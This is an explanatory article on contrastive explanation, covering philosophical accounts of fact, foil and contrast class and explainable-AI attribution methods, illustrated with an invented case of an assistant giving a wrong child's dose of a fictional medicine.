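# Contrastive foils in explaining why a model produced a harmful output

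## Why a question about a harmful output needs an alternative

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why this rather than that?" Philosophers developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. Artificial intelligence researchers have since adopted it because people often need to know why a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, gave a harmful answer. The standard illustration involves Willie Sutton, who robbed roughly a hundred American banks between the late 1920s and his last arrest in 1952. According to legend, when someone asked him why he robbed banks, he answered "because that's where the money is".

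Sutton's answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anyone at all. In the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's 1981 version of the story, which Gijsbers (2018) repeats in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, the questioner is a priest who wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading a morally good life. The words "why do you rob banks?" could express either question. Besch and Gerstenberg, who open *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* with the same story, observe that people rarely state the alternative they have in mind and leave the listener to infer it.

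Sutton denied saying the line. According to Banking Exchange's *The unexpurgated search for Willie Sutton*, his 1976 memoir credited it to "some enterprising reporter". He wrote instead that he robbed banks because he loved doing it and that the money was only "the chips", which does answer the priest's question.

### Fact, foil and contrast class

The *fact* is the outcome that needs explaining, which in this report is the model's output. The *foil* is the alternative outcome with which the questioner compares it. The *contrast class* is the set of alternatives, stated or implied, from which the question picks out the fact. Sutton and the priest both took the fact to be that Sutton robbed banks, but Sutton's foil was robbing somewhere else, while the priest's foil was not robbing at all. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) calls the fact the "topic" of the question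 and includes it in the contrast class along with the alternatives.

Gijsbers traces the subject to Fred Dretske, who wrote about contrastive statements in 1972, and then to van Fraassen and Garfinkel, who applied contrasts to explanation. Dretske approached the subject through emphasis. Roche and Roche recount one of his cases in *Dretske on self-knowledge and contrastive focus*. Clyde, a bachelor, will inherit a great deal of money if he marries by the age of thirty, but he wants to go on living like a bachelor. He marries Bertha, an archaeologist who spends eleven months of every year abroad. Why did Clyde *marry* Bertha? He did it to qualify for the inheritance. Why did Clyde marry *Bertha*? He chose her because she would hardly ever be at home. The two questions use identical words, but the stress works like a "rather than" clause, so the inheritance is a true answer to the first question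 and a false answer to the second.

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel concluded that all explanation is contrastive, even when it seems to involve no comparison. Van Fraassen's example was the question of why Adam ate the apple. It might mean why Adam rather than somebody else ate it, why he ate it rather than doing something else with it, or why he ate the apple rather than some other food. Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, gives a possible cause for each reading: the other person disliked apples, apples are of little use for anything but eating, and nothing else nourishing was available. Each of these answers makes sense only for its own reading.

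The same problem arises even when two well-informed people agree on every relevant cause, so it is not just a matter of careless wording. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, borrows a case from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré in which a peasant blames a famine in India on drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to stock reserves of food. Both causes are real, but they answer different questions. The drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves may explain why the famine occurred in India rather than in some other country. The next section discusses Lipton's difference condition, which states what a cause must do to explain a contrast.

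Some philosophers dispute that every explanation has a foil. Gijsbers notes that they can reply that Sutton did explain why he robbed banks and the priest simply wanted to hear more, or that Sutton gave one part of a full explanation and the priest wanted a different part. An investigator need not take sides, because on either view the priest didn't get what he asked for.

Van Fraassen adds that a why-question presupposes that the fact is true and that everything else in the contrast class is false. If either presupposition fails, the right response is to deny it, which he calls a correction, rather than to give an explanation. He also holds that the question depends on what kind of reason the questioner has in mind, as well as on the fact and the contrast class. Somebody who asks why an electrical conductor has warped may want the events that led up to it, or the standing conditions that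 allowed those events to have that effect, such as a strong magnetic field. Similarly, "Why does the blood circulate?" has one good answer about the heart pumping and another about carrying oxygen to the tissues.

### How a language model arrives at an output

A language model produces text one *token* at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a number such as 50 may be one token or two, depending on the model's vocabulary. Given all the text so far, the model computes a raw score, a *logit*, for every token in that vocabulary. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

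$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. A token with a higher logit always ends up with a higher probability. $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose: below 1 it concentrates probability on the leading tokens, above 1 it spreads probability out, and at exactly 1 it drops out of the formula.

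The software then chooses a token, either by taking the most probable one every time (*greedy* choice) or by drawing at random according to the probabilities (*sampled* choice). With sampling, a token with probability 0.2 comes up about once in five draws. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new logits, and the process repeats until the reply ends.

Contrastive questions suit language models unusually well because the alternatives at each step of a reply are known. They are the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model outputs exactly one of them, and anyone with access to the logits can calculate the probability of each of the others. Someone who asks why a famine happened, by comparison, has to decide what the alternatives were and can only guess how likely each was.

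Van Fraassen proposed that a good answer should favour the fact over the alternatives in its contrast class by shifting probability towards the fact and away from them. An answer can do this even if the fact itself becomes less probable. In his example, ten candidates each start with a probability just under 10 per cent. After the answer is given, one has a probability of 9 per cent and the other nine have fallen to almost nothing. That candidate is slightly less probable than before, but now far more probable than the others. A cause may therefore explain why a model produced one token rather than another without having made that token likely.

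When a model samples its output instead of choosing greedily, it can respond to the same request with the harmful answer on one run and the foil on the next. Only the random draw explains why those two runs differed. An investigator can still explain why the harmful answer had the probability it did, and why that probability was higher or lower than the foil's.

Many of the foils that matter are whole replies rather than single tokens, and the most common is a reply in which the model declines. A model may decline because it treats the request as unacceptable (a *refusal*), as when someone asks for help poisoning a neighbour, or because it lacks the knowledge to answer (an *abstention*). The two are easy to confuse because the wording can be the same ("I can't help with that"), but they have different causes. An assistant that is very strict about dangerous requests can still make up an answer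 to a harmless question about which it has no information.

### A running example: the child's dose

In an invented case, a parent asks an assistant how much of a fictional medicine to give a child. The assistant answers 50 mg, which is ten times the right dose of 5 mg. The company that runs the assistant later finds the exchange in its logs, and somebody there asks why the model gave that answer.

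The fact is the reply of 50 mg. The company could compare it with any of these foils:

- **Declining to answer.** An investigator with this foil looks for whatever led the model to treat the request as one it should answer, such as training that rewarded helpful replies to medical questions.
- **Answering 5 mg.** Here the search is for a fault in the information that the model drew on, for instance web pages that give the adult dose without saying so.
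- **Answering 500 mg.** The cause would be something that pulled the model towards this particular wrong number, perhaps a package size of 50 mg that often appears beside the medicine's name.
- **What last month's version answered.** Supposing that it gave 5 mg, the investigator looks for something that changed between the versions, such as a new round of training or new standing instructions from the company.
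- **What the same model answers to a differently worded request.** If a rewording brings out the right dose, the cause lies in some feature of the parent's phrasing, such as a brand name in place of the generic one.

All of these causes could be present at once. A safety team that reports "the model treats dosing questions as routine" and a data team that reports "the model learned from a bad page" may seem to disagree about the incident, and may argue about whose diagnosis is right. Like the peasant and the official, each team has explained the 50 mg against a foil that the other did not have in mind. The repairs also differ, since removing the bad page would not make the model more cautious about doses in general.

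The first item on the list still combines two foils. If the company thinks an assistant should never tell a stranger what dose to give a child, the foil is a refusal. If the company is willing to let the assistant give doses it has good information about, the foil is an abstention, and the investigator should ask why the model gave a confident number without a sound basis.

Some of these foils are outputs that can be checked, and others never happened. Last month's version did give some answer, and anyone can enter the reworded request and see the result, but no log contains the refusal that the parent should perhaps have received. When the foil is supposed to be an actual output, van Fraassen's point about presuppositions becomes a practical check. Someone at the company may ask why the new version gets the dose wrong when the old one got it right. If the old version also answered 50 mg,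 the update did not introduce the error, and searching the changes for its source would waste hours.

People can agree on the fact and the foil and still need different kinds of answer. Suppose they all want to know why a model answered a harmful question rather than refusing. An engineer may want to know which internal components led the model to answer, a training team may want the examples that taught it to do so, and a regulator may want to know why the company released an assistant that answers such questions. Naming the foil removes one large source of confusion, but the investigator still has to ask what sort of cause would be useful.

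Khalifa requires that a foil be something an inquirer could reasonably have expected in the same circumstances. A looser definition would admit nonsense such as "why does 2+2=4 rather than London being in Asia?" He models the requirement on everyday reproach. Someone who complains that a flatmate left the dishes dirty rather than swapping chores implies that he could have swapped. Questions about harmful outputs are usually complaints of a similar kind, so Khalifa's requirement matters for them. Suppose the foil is the correct dose, 5 mg. If that dose appeared nowhere in the model's training data or the conversation, nobody had reason to expect the model to produce it, except by luck. The reasonable complaint would then be that the model answered at all, and the foil to investigate would be an abstention.

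## What a cause must do to explain one outcome rather than another

Anyone with full access to a language model can record every calculation that led from the parent's question to the answer of 50 mg. That record would contain all the causes inside the model but still might not help the company. Lipton gives the example of a car that belches thick black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke, derived from laws of nature and the state of the engine, would include many causes that the engine also needs to run. Removing one of those might stop the car altogether. The owner wants to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally, and so needs a way to pick out the causes that explain that difference. Philosophers disagree about how to do this, and their tests give different results in some ordinary cases involving a model.

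### Explaining the fact and ruling out the foil

In the simplest test, the investigator explains the fact on its own, then points out that the fact ruled out the foil. Lipton calls this the exclusion model and links it to a 1988 paper by Dennis Temple, who held that "P rather than Q" means no more than "P and not Q", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. David-Hillel Ruben proposed a looser version in 1987. Aizawa (2025), in *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, illustrates it with the question of why Adam rather than Brad ate an apple. One explains why Adam ate it, then how his eating it "eclipsed" Brad's, perhaps because no apple was left.

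This works only if the fact and the foil are *incompatible*, meaning that they could not both have happened. In many contrasts, they are *compatible*. Lipton's example is the question of why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a brain disease that develops in a small share of people with untreated syphilis. Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting paresis too, so the second step fails. But the question still has a good answer if Smith had syphilis and Jones did not.

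The exclusion model also fails when the fact and the foil are incompatible. Suppose Johnson beat Christie in a race at high altitude because Johnson runs especially well in thin air and Christie does not. The altitude does not explain why Johnson beat Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. The exclusion model implies that it does, because Johnson's win ruled out a win by either rival. Similarly, an answer of 50 mg rules out both answering 5 mg and declining to answer. If training that rewarded helpful replies explained why the model answered 50 mg rather than declining, then on the exclusion model it would also explain why the model answered 50 mg rather than 5 mg. A data team looking for the source of the wrong number would then get an explanation about helpfulness.

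An assistant can decline and still answer, for example by writing that it is unable to give medical advice and then giving a dose in the next sentence. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, imagines someone asking why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear when Adam had meant to eat both. The right response is to restate the question as why he ate only the apple, rather than only the pear or both fruits. Similarly, if the 50 mg dose came with a warning, the company should ask why the assistant gave a warning and a dose rather than a warning alone.

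Temple equates "P rather than Q" with "P and not Q". Gijsbers raises a separate objection to this, taken from Lipton's book *Inference to the Best Explanation*. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*. His preference for contemporary plays explains that choice, but not why he went out at all. A contrast can therefore be easier to explain than the fact alone. Carroll, who defends a view like Temple's, replied that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with the example of a theatregoer who hates contemporary plays and hates older ones even more. This man's preference explains why he chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but not why he was in a theatre.

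According to Gijsbers, a contrastive question allows the person answering to take for granted that one of the two outcomes happened. An investigator who asks why the assistant answered 50 mg rather than 5 mg can therefore take for granted that it gave one of those doses. Explaining why it answered at all requires a different foil.

### Would the cause have produced the foil?

David Lewis proposed in 1986 that an explanation of "P rather than Q" must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. His example was his 1979 trip to Monash University in Australia. Monash's invitation explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. His wish to visit a place where he had good friends also helped cause the trip, but it does not explain the contrast, because he had good friends in Oxford too and the wish would have helped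 cause a trip there.

Lewis's test gives sensible results for the simplest versions of the dose example. Suppose training has given the model a disposition to answer medical questions. That disposition explains why the assistant answered 50 mg rather than declining, because it would not have been one of the causes of a refusal. It does not explain why the assistant answered 50 mg rather than 5 mg, because it would also have helped to cause an answer of 5 mg.

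Lipton objects that the test accepts too many causes. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, but it would still pass the test, since it caused the trip to Monash and would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton considers a revised test, in which a cause passes only if nothing of its kind would have caused the foil. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, the revised test correctly rejects the Monash invitation when both universities invited him. But it also wrongly rejects that invitation when only Monash invited him, because a trip to Oxford would still have required an invitation.

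Lewis's original test is even easier to pass when the contrasts are compatible. If Smith and Jones both had syphilis, Smith's syphilis does not explain why he rather than Jones contracted paresis. But it passes the test, because it could never have caused Jones's paresis. Under the same test, India's failure to stock food would explain why a famine struck India rather than Egypt, even if Egypt had no reserves either.

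### Lipton's difference condition

Lipton built his own account on the *method of difference*, a rule for finding causes that the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill described. The investigator compares a case in which an effect occurs with one in which it does not. If the cases share every possible cause except one, which is present only when the effect occurs, that one is a cause of the effect. Controlled experiments follow this pattern. Lipton adapted Mill's method of discovering causes to identify which known causes explain a contrast.

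He called the resulting rule the difference condition. In the 2004 edition of his book, quoted in a review by Lyons (2006), he says that an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q". That difference consists of something that helped to bring P about and "the absence of a corresponding event in the case of not-Q". If P is Smith having paresis, then not-Q is Jones not having it, and the corresponding event would be Jones having syphilis. The comparison is with not-Q because Q never happened and so has no causes to inspect.

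*Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) quotes an earlier wording, from 1990, that has "in the history of not-Q" where the later one has "in the case of not-Q". The later wording suits a single run of a model better, because answering 50 mg and not answering 5 mg have the same history in that run, so nothing could be present in the history of the first and absent from the history of the second.

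The difference condition handles the invitations correctly. The invitation from Monash explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not invite him too. For the same reason, Lipton's and Lewis's tests can give different results for the dose. Suppose the assistant searches the web before it answers and finds a page giving the adult dose of 50 mg. If it finds no page giving 5 mg, both philosophers would say the adult page explains why it answered 50 mg rather than 5 mg. If it also finds a page giving 5 mg as the correct dose for a child, the adult page still explains the contrast on Lewis's test. It does not on Lipton's, because each dose had a page behind it. The investigator then has to find out why the model followed the adult page rather than the other, perhaps because it came first in the results.

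Lipton's verdict is more useful here. Deleting the adult page would correct this reply, but the assistant would still favour whichever page came first the next time two sources disagreed.

The table applies the three accounts to several versions of the case. The last row compares the new version of the model with last month's, which answered 5 mg. Phrased like the paresis question, the question in that row is why the new version rather than the old one answered 50 mg.

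| Proposed cause | Contrast | Exclusion model | Lewis's test | Difference condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to answer medical questions | 50 mg rather than declining | Explains | Explains | Explains, if nothing comparable favoured declining |
| Disposition to answer medical questions | 50 mg rather than 5 mg | Explains | Does not explain | Does not explain |
| Page giving 50 mg, with no page giving 5 mg | 50 mg rather than 5 mg | Explains | Explains | Explains |
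| Page giving 50 mg, alongside a page giving 5 mg | 50 mg rather than 5 mg | Explains | Explains | Does not explain |
| Page giving 50 mg, which both versions found in their own searches | New version rather than old answered 50 mg | Cannot explain, since neither answer prevents the other | Explains | Does not explain |

The qualification in the first row matters because developers often train a model both to be helpful and to decline certain requests. If this model had also learned to decline questions about children's doses, something would have favoured each outcome, as when both universities invited Lewis. The investigator would then need to explain why the disposition to answer prevailed over the disposition to decline, as well as citing it.

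### One question about two cases, or two questions

Gijsbers argues that the question about Smith and Jones is really two questions: why did Smith get paresis instead of staying free of it, and why did Jones stay free of it instead of getting it? Philosophers have misread it, he says, as a single question with a fact and a foil. He calls such a pair a *contrast of parallels*. Both questions have the same alternatives, but a different one came true in each. A single generalisation, applied to each man, answers both: people with untreated syphilis, and no others, get paresis. By comparison, explaining why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away requires applying a generalisation such as "hungry people eat the food they see" only once.

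If Gijsbers is right, compatible contrasts are not single contrasts, so they should not count against the exclusion model or Lewis's test. Both accounts would still fail on counterexamples whose outcomes are incompatible. The race at high altitude has only one winner, and Lewis could not visit Monash and Oxford at once.

His reading also raises the standard for comparing two versions of a model. Miller's formal account likewise separates such comparisons from questions about a single situation. Almost any update changes many things, so pointing to one of them isn't enough. The company needs a generalisation that covers both results, for instance that the model gives adult doses when its instructions require a one-line answer and asks about age when they don't. It can then test that generalisation on other medicines.

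But most people with syphilis never develop paresis. Similarly, when a model samples its output, the new version might answer 50 mg in one run out of ten and the old version never. Gijsbers thinks that Smith's syphilis still explains his paresis, but he offers a weaker standard for anyone who disagrees. A good answer must fully explain one half of the pair and leave room for an explanation of the other. If the old instructions made an answer of 50 mg impossible, they explain why the old version never gave it. Removing them made the error possible, and the explanation need not cover why the error occurred in this particular run.

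### Which absences and which differences count

Lipton lists several problems that his condition leaves open, including how to decide which event "corresponds" to the cause. Cambridge did not invite Lewis in 1979 either, but that has no bearing on why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton observes that people usually know which absence is relevant, but admits that he has no principled way to identify it.

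*Rethinking Explanations* (2026) contains one suggestion for identifying the corresponding event. It comes from a version of the difference condition for description logics, which are formal languages for stating facts about individuals and the classes they belong to. In such a language, the fact has a justification, a set of statements from which it follows. The foil does not follow from what is known, so a direct translation of Lipton compares that justification with a hypothesis, a set of statements that would make the foil follow if added. For the foil of 5 mg, the hypothesis might be that the search found a page with the child's dose. The corresponding event is then whatever the foil would have needed but lacked.

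Absences also cause trouble when they are cited as causes of the fact. Lavelle and colleagues discuss milk that went off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, but nobody would blame her. Diagnoses of AI failures often cite something missing, such as a filter, a warning or a set of training examples, but the list of missing things is endless. For example, no pharmacist read the reply before the parent saw it, and no power cut stopped the assistant from sending it.

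A foil narrows down which absences can explain an outcome. If last month's version was instructed to ask the child's age and this month's is not, the missing instruction is a difference between them. Neither version had a pharmacist, so that absence cannot explain why their answers differed, though it might explain why this company's assistant made the error and a hospital's did not. Lavelle and colleagues argue that absences explain when they meet the standards of contrastive explanation in a particular context. They add that earlier versions of the theory need a significant adjustment to allow for this. The need is clear from Lipton's wording, in which the absence is on the foil's side of the comparison.

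Another of Lipton's open problems is that two cases seldom differ in only one respect. Suppose an update changed both the model's training and its standing instructions, and the answer went from 5 mg to 50 mg. The company can undo the changes one at a time. If undoing either one restores 5 mg, the error required both. If the answer returns to 5 mg only when both are undone, each change was enough to produce the error on its own. In the second case, an investigator who undid only one change would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the change played no part. Differences can also have opposite effects. The new training might have made the model more careful about children, while the new instructions required brief answers. The training would then be a difference between the versions but not a cause of the 50 mg answer, so the difference condition rules it out.

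### How similar the fact and the foil must be

Differences are informative only between cases that are otherwise similar. *Rethinking Explanations* concludes that the difference condition alone may not be enough to explain a contrast, and adds two properties meant to capture what the explanations of fact and foil should share and where they should differ. Lipton himself held that a sensible question requires "a largely similar history, against which the differences stand out" (quoted in Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, 2017).

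The philosopher Eric Barnes made this requirement stricter in 1994. On his view, it makes sense to ask why P rather than Q only if P and Q are possible outcomes of a single type of causal process. Johnson winning and Christie winning meet the requirement because both are possible outcomes of a race.

Barnes's restriction is useful for AI products because many companies pair their model with a filter, a separate program that reads each reply and replaces unacceptable ones with a fixed message. Asking why the model answered 50 mg rather than "This content is not available" mixes up the two programs, since the 50 mg came from the model and the fixed message would have come from the filter. An engineer who searched inside the model would not find the cause of the missing message. It is better to ask one question about each program: why did the model write a dose rather than a refusal, and why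 did the filter let the reply through rather than blocking it?

Barnes's requirement rules out less when the investigator describes the process more broadly. A regulator may treat the whole product as the process, from the parent's request to the reply, and both outcomes then belong to it. The requirement therefore helps only after the investigator has said which system the explanation is about.

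### Building the missing case

Lipton concedes that his condition applies straightforwardly only when there are two actual cases to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer to compare it with. A particle swerved rather than moving in a straight line because it passed through a field, and the foil is what the particle would have done without the field. In the dose example, the parent never received a refusal or the correct answer, so both are foils of this kind.

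Lipton thinks that even a comparison between two people is a substitute for the ideal one, between Smith and the same Smith in a world where he did not get paresis. Nobody can observe that world, so investigators "find or construct a doppelganger instance" in this one. Jones is a poor copy of Smith, and no country is a close copy of India. A language model allows much better copies. The company can run the same version on the same request with the same settings and change one thing, such as a page in the search results. If the software chooses tokens greedily, a new answer must come from that change, unless tiny numerical variations between runs caused it. If the software samples tokens, the company should compare how often each answer appears across many runs with the change and many without it.

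The company still has to decide what to change. Asking how things would have been different if the assistant had not answered 50 mg means reasoning backwards from an effect to its causes, and Lewis pointed out that such questions are especially vague. Lipton replies that a specific foil makes them less vague. It narrows the alternatives from anything other than 50 mg to an answer of 5 mg. A foil taken from an actual second case also holds fixed everything the two cases share, including features the investigator has never noticed.

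A case that the investigator builds settles less. Deleting the adult page might produce an answer of 5 mg, but so might adding a page for children or stating the child's age in the request. Each experiment would reveal a real way to get the foil, but the foil itself would give no reason to favour one over the others. If last month's version had found a page for children, comparing the two versions would have pointed to the absence of that page.

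The comparison case also has to end in the foil outcome. Aizawa argues that Lipton's account has limited application to laboratory work, because philosophers' contrastive questions assume that the foil did not occur, while in a controlled experiment both results did. In his example, Hodgkin and Huxley changed the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane by 65 millivolts, and the first current flowed inward when the fibre was in seawater and outward when it was in a sodium-free liquid. Asking why the current flowed inward in one liquid and outward in the other is different from asking why it flowed inward in one and *not* inward in the other. The second question would still make sense if there had been no current at all in the sodium-free liquid.

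The same distinction applies if the company rewords the parent's request and the assistant then declines. The experiment is evidence that the original wording helped to produce 50 mg rather than a refusal. It doesn't show why the assistant answered 50 mg rather than 5 mg, since neither run produced 5 mg. To find that out, the company would have to keep making changes until a run produced 5 mg.

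## Contrastive explanation in explainable AI

Many changes could turn the assistant's answer of 50 mg into 5 mg, and an investigator who finds one still has to decide whether it answers the question. Explainable AI, the field that develops ways to explain the outputs of AI systems to people, offers definitions that help with that decision and methods for models too large to trace by hand.

### Two kinds of contrastive question

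Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, restated Lipton's difference condition in terms of *structural causal models*. In such a model, some variables get their values from outside, and each of the others has a rule for calculating its value from other variables. To find out what would have happened if one variable had been different, an investigator sets it to the new value, ignoring its own rule, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

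A toy model of the dose example needs four variables. Three of them describe the situation: whether the search found a page giving the adult dose, whether it found a page giving the child's dose, and whether the company's instructions mention age. The fourth is the answer, which follows these rules:

- If the search found a child's page, the assistant answers 5 mg.
- If the search found only an adult page and the instructions mention age, the assistant works out the child's dose and answers 5 mg.
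- If the search found only an adult page and the instructions do not mention age, the assistant answers 50 mg.
- If the search found neither page, the assistant declines.

When the parent asked, the search found only the adult page and the instructions did not mention age.

The rules can describe a program that has only learned correlations. Miller's example is a program that identifies insects and spiders from features such as their legs, wings and eyes. An animal's eight legs help cause the program to output "spider", even though they don't cause the animal to be a spider.

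A *counterfactual question*, in Miller's terms, asks why this output occurred rather than another that did not, in the same situation. The answer is a pair of values, $\langle X = x, X = y \rangle$, where $X$ is a variable or group of variables. The pair is a contrastive cause if it meets five conditions:

1. $X = x$ is at least part of a cause of the fact in the actual situation.
2. The foil did not occur in that situation.
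3. $X = y$ is at least part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the rules allow.
4. The two halves of the pair have no values in common, which is the difference condition.
5. Adding another variable to $X$ would break one of the other conditions.

A value is a cause of an outcome if changing it would have prevented the outcome. Sometimes several values have to change together, and then each is part of a cause.

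If the foil is 5 mg, two pairs qualify. One is the absence of a child's page and its presence. The other is instructions that do not mention age and instructions that do. The adult page helped cause the 50 mg answer, but it fails the third condition because its absence could never help produce 5 mg. If the foil is declining, the adult page is the only cause that qualifies. Without it the assistant would have declined, whereas a child's page or an instruction about age would only have changed the dose.

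A *bi-factual question* asks why one output occurred in this situation and a different one in another actual situation. Miller's definition is simpler here because the investigator does not have to imagine a situation that produces the foil. The value $x$ must help cause the fact in the first situation, and $y$ must help cause the other output in the second. Suppose last month's instructions mentioned age, and the search found the same pages then as now. The missing instruction is the only cause of the difference between last month's 5 mg and today's 50 mg. The absence of the child's page was a correct answer to the counterfactual question, but it does not answer this one because the page was missing both times.

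The two questions can also have entirely different answers. Suppose the pages and instructions were the same in both months, but the company retrained the model in between. The old version divided the adult dose by ten whenever a request mentioned a child. Miller's general definition allows a cause to include rules as well as values, so the changed rule is the cause of the difference. The answer to the counterfactual question cannot include that cause, because the question varies only the values and keeps the current rules. An investigator who studied only the current version could correctly report the missing page and the missing instruction without discovering that retraining had introduced the error.

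In Miller's example, both questions have the same answer. The program labelled a picture as a bee rather than a fly because the insect had a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly has no stinger and two wings. Comparing that picture with an actual picture of a fly gives the same differences. The answers differ when the foil could come about in several ways and the comparison case is an example of only one.

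Bi-factual questions also cover cases where the outcome stayed the same. If the company rewrites its instructions and the assistant still answers 50 mg, someone may ask why the fix made no difference. Miller knew of no earlier work in explainable AI on comparisons between two actual cases, although he cites a study in which some intensive-care clinicians asked to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

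*Why this and not that?* (2025) develops a related approach in formal logic. It looks for three statements: one that is true of the actual case, a replacement for it, and one that stays in place throughout. The first and third together must imply the fact and rule out the foil, while the second and third together must do the reverse. In the dose example, the first could be that the instructions do not mention age, the second that they do, and the third that the search found an adult page and no child's page. The method chooses one of the smallest combinations that work, whereas Miller's fifth condition includes as many differences as will fit.

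### The direction that separates fact from foil

Miller's definitions assume the investigator knows the rules. A language model's rules consist of millions or billions of numbers, and few of its internal variables have a predefined meaning. Researchers therefore turned to *attribution*, which divides a measured quantity among the parts of the input or of the model. A contrastive attribution divides the model's preference for the fact over the foil.

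Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, worked with classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A classifier of this kind turns a text into a list of numbers, the vector $h$. Each label has a vector of its own, $w$, and its logit is the dot product $w \cdot h$: the program multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Subtracting the foil's logit from the fact's gives

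$$w_{\text{fact}} \cdot h - w_{\text{foil}} \cdot h = (w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}) \cdot h = u \cdot h$$

The vector $u$ is the direction that separates the fact from the foil. Any part of $h$ at right angles to $u$ changes both logits by the same amount and so has no effect on the choice between them. Jacovi and colleagues remove those parts by projecting $h$ onto $u$:

$$C(h) = \frac{u \cdot h}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

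The last step of a typical language model has the same form, with one vector for each token. Suppose $h$ has only two entries in the dose example. The first is 1 and represents how much the text looks like a request for a dose. The second is 0.5 and represents how strongly the search results point to adult figures. Let the vector for "50" be (4, 1), the vector for "5" be (4, −1), and the vector for "Sorry", which would begin a refusal, be (−2, 0).

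If the foil is "5", $u$ is (0, 2). The first entry of $h$ then contributes nothing, so the whole preference of 1 comes from the adult figures. If the foil is "Sorry", $u$ is (6, 1), and the preference is 6.5, of which 6 comes from the text looking like a request for a dose. Changing the foil changes the explanation, even though the input and the output are the same.

To find out which features of a text affect the choice, Jacovi and colleagues remove a feature and see how the probabilities change. If $p$ stands for the probabilities before the removal and $q$ for those after it, their measure is

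$$\delta = \frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}} + p_{\text{foil}}} - \frac{q_{\text{fact}}}{q_{\text{fact}} + q_{\text{foil}}}$$

Dividing by the sum of the two probabilities excludes all other labels from the comparison. If the fact starts with probability 0.6 and the foil with 0.2, and removing a feature changes both to 0.3, then $\delta$ is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so the feature supported the fact against this foil. A negative value can mean that the feature supported the foil.

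One experiment used RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, trained to guess which of 27 professions a person had from a short biography. The researchers then removed gender information from the model's internal vector. This had the largest effect on the choice of paralegal rather than attorney ($\delta$ = 0.804), followed by professor rather than teacher ($\delta$ = 0.225). In the data, 9 per cent of the paralegals were men, compared with 62 per cent of the attorneys.

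The effect of hiding names and pronouns also depended heavily on the foil. When the model chose paralegal, the average effect was 10.5 per cent with attorney as the foil and about 0.02 per cent with composer. An auditor who asked only why the model chose paralegal rather than composer would have concluded that names and pronouns hardly mattered.

The team found a similar pattern when the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The model tends to say the second sentence follows when all its main words also appear in the first. Removing information about this overlap had an effect of 0.433 with "neither" as the foil, but only 0.006 with "contradicts". The model used the overlap to tell "follows" from "neither", but hardly at all to tell "follows" from "contradicts".

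To check the method, the team planted artificial tokens in the training data that revealed the label, and the method correctly identified them. However, the technique for removing a concept such as gender deletes only information that a linear calculation can recover from the last layer. If the removal changes nothing, the last layer did not use the concept in that form, but an earlier layer may have.

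### Scoring the words in a prompt

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted attribution to models that choose among tens of thousands of tokens. In their opening example, GPT-2, an early language model, completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A standard attribution usually gives most of the credit to the last word, "from", which shows that a verb ending in "-ing" should come next. But that doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". The word that matters is "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking", because "stop" suggests that the next word will be something unwelcome.

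They modified three existing methods. Here $q(y \mid x)$ is the model's score for token $y$ given input $x$, $y_t$ is the token the model produced, $y_f$ is the foil, and $x_i$ is the vector representing the $i$-th input token.

The *contrastive gradient norm* uses the gradient, which shows how quickly the difference between the two scores changes as the numbers in $x_i$ change:

$$S^*_{GN}(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big) \right\rVert_1$$

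The double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This sum measures how sensitive the choice is to a word, but not which of the two tokens the word favours.

*Contrastive gradient × input* takes the dot product of the same gradient and the token's vector:

$$S^*_{GI}(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big) \cdot x_i$$

A positive score means that the word favours the token produced, and a negative score means that it favours the foil.

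*Contrastive erasure* replaces the token's vector with zeros and runs the model again. If $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$, then

$$S^*_{E}(x_i) = \big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

If erasing "child" from the parent's request raises the score of "50" from 4.5 to 4.7 and lowers the score of "5" from 3.5 to 2.5, the contrastive score for "child" is −0.2 − 1.0 = −1.2. The negative score means that the word raised the score of the right dose, "5", relative to "50", but something else outweighed it.

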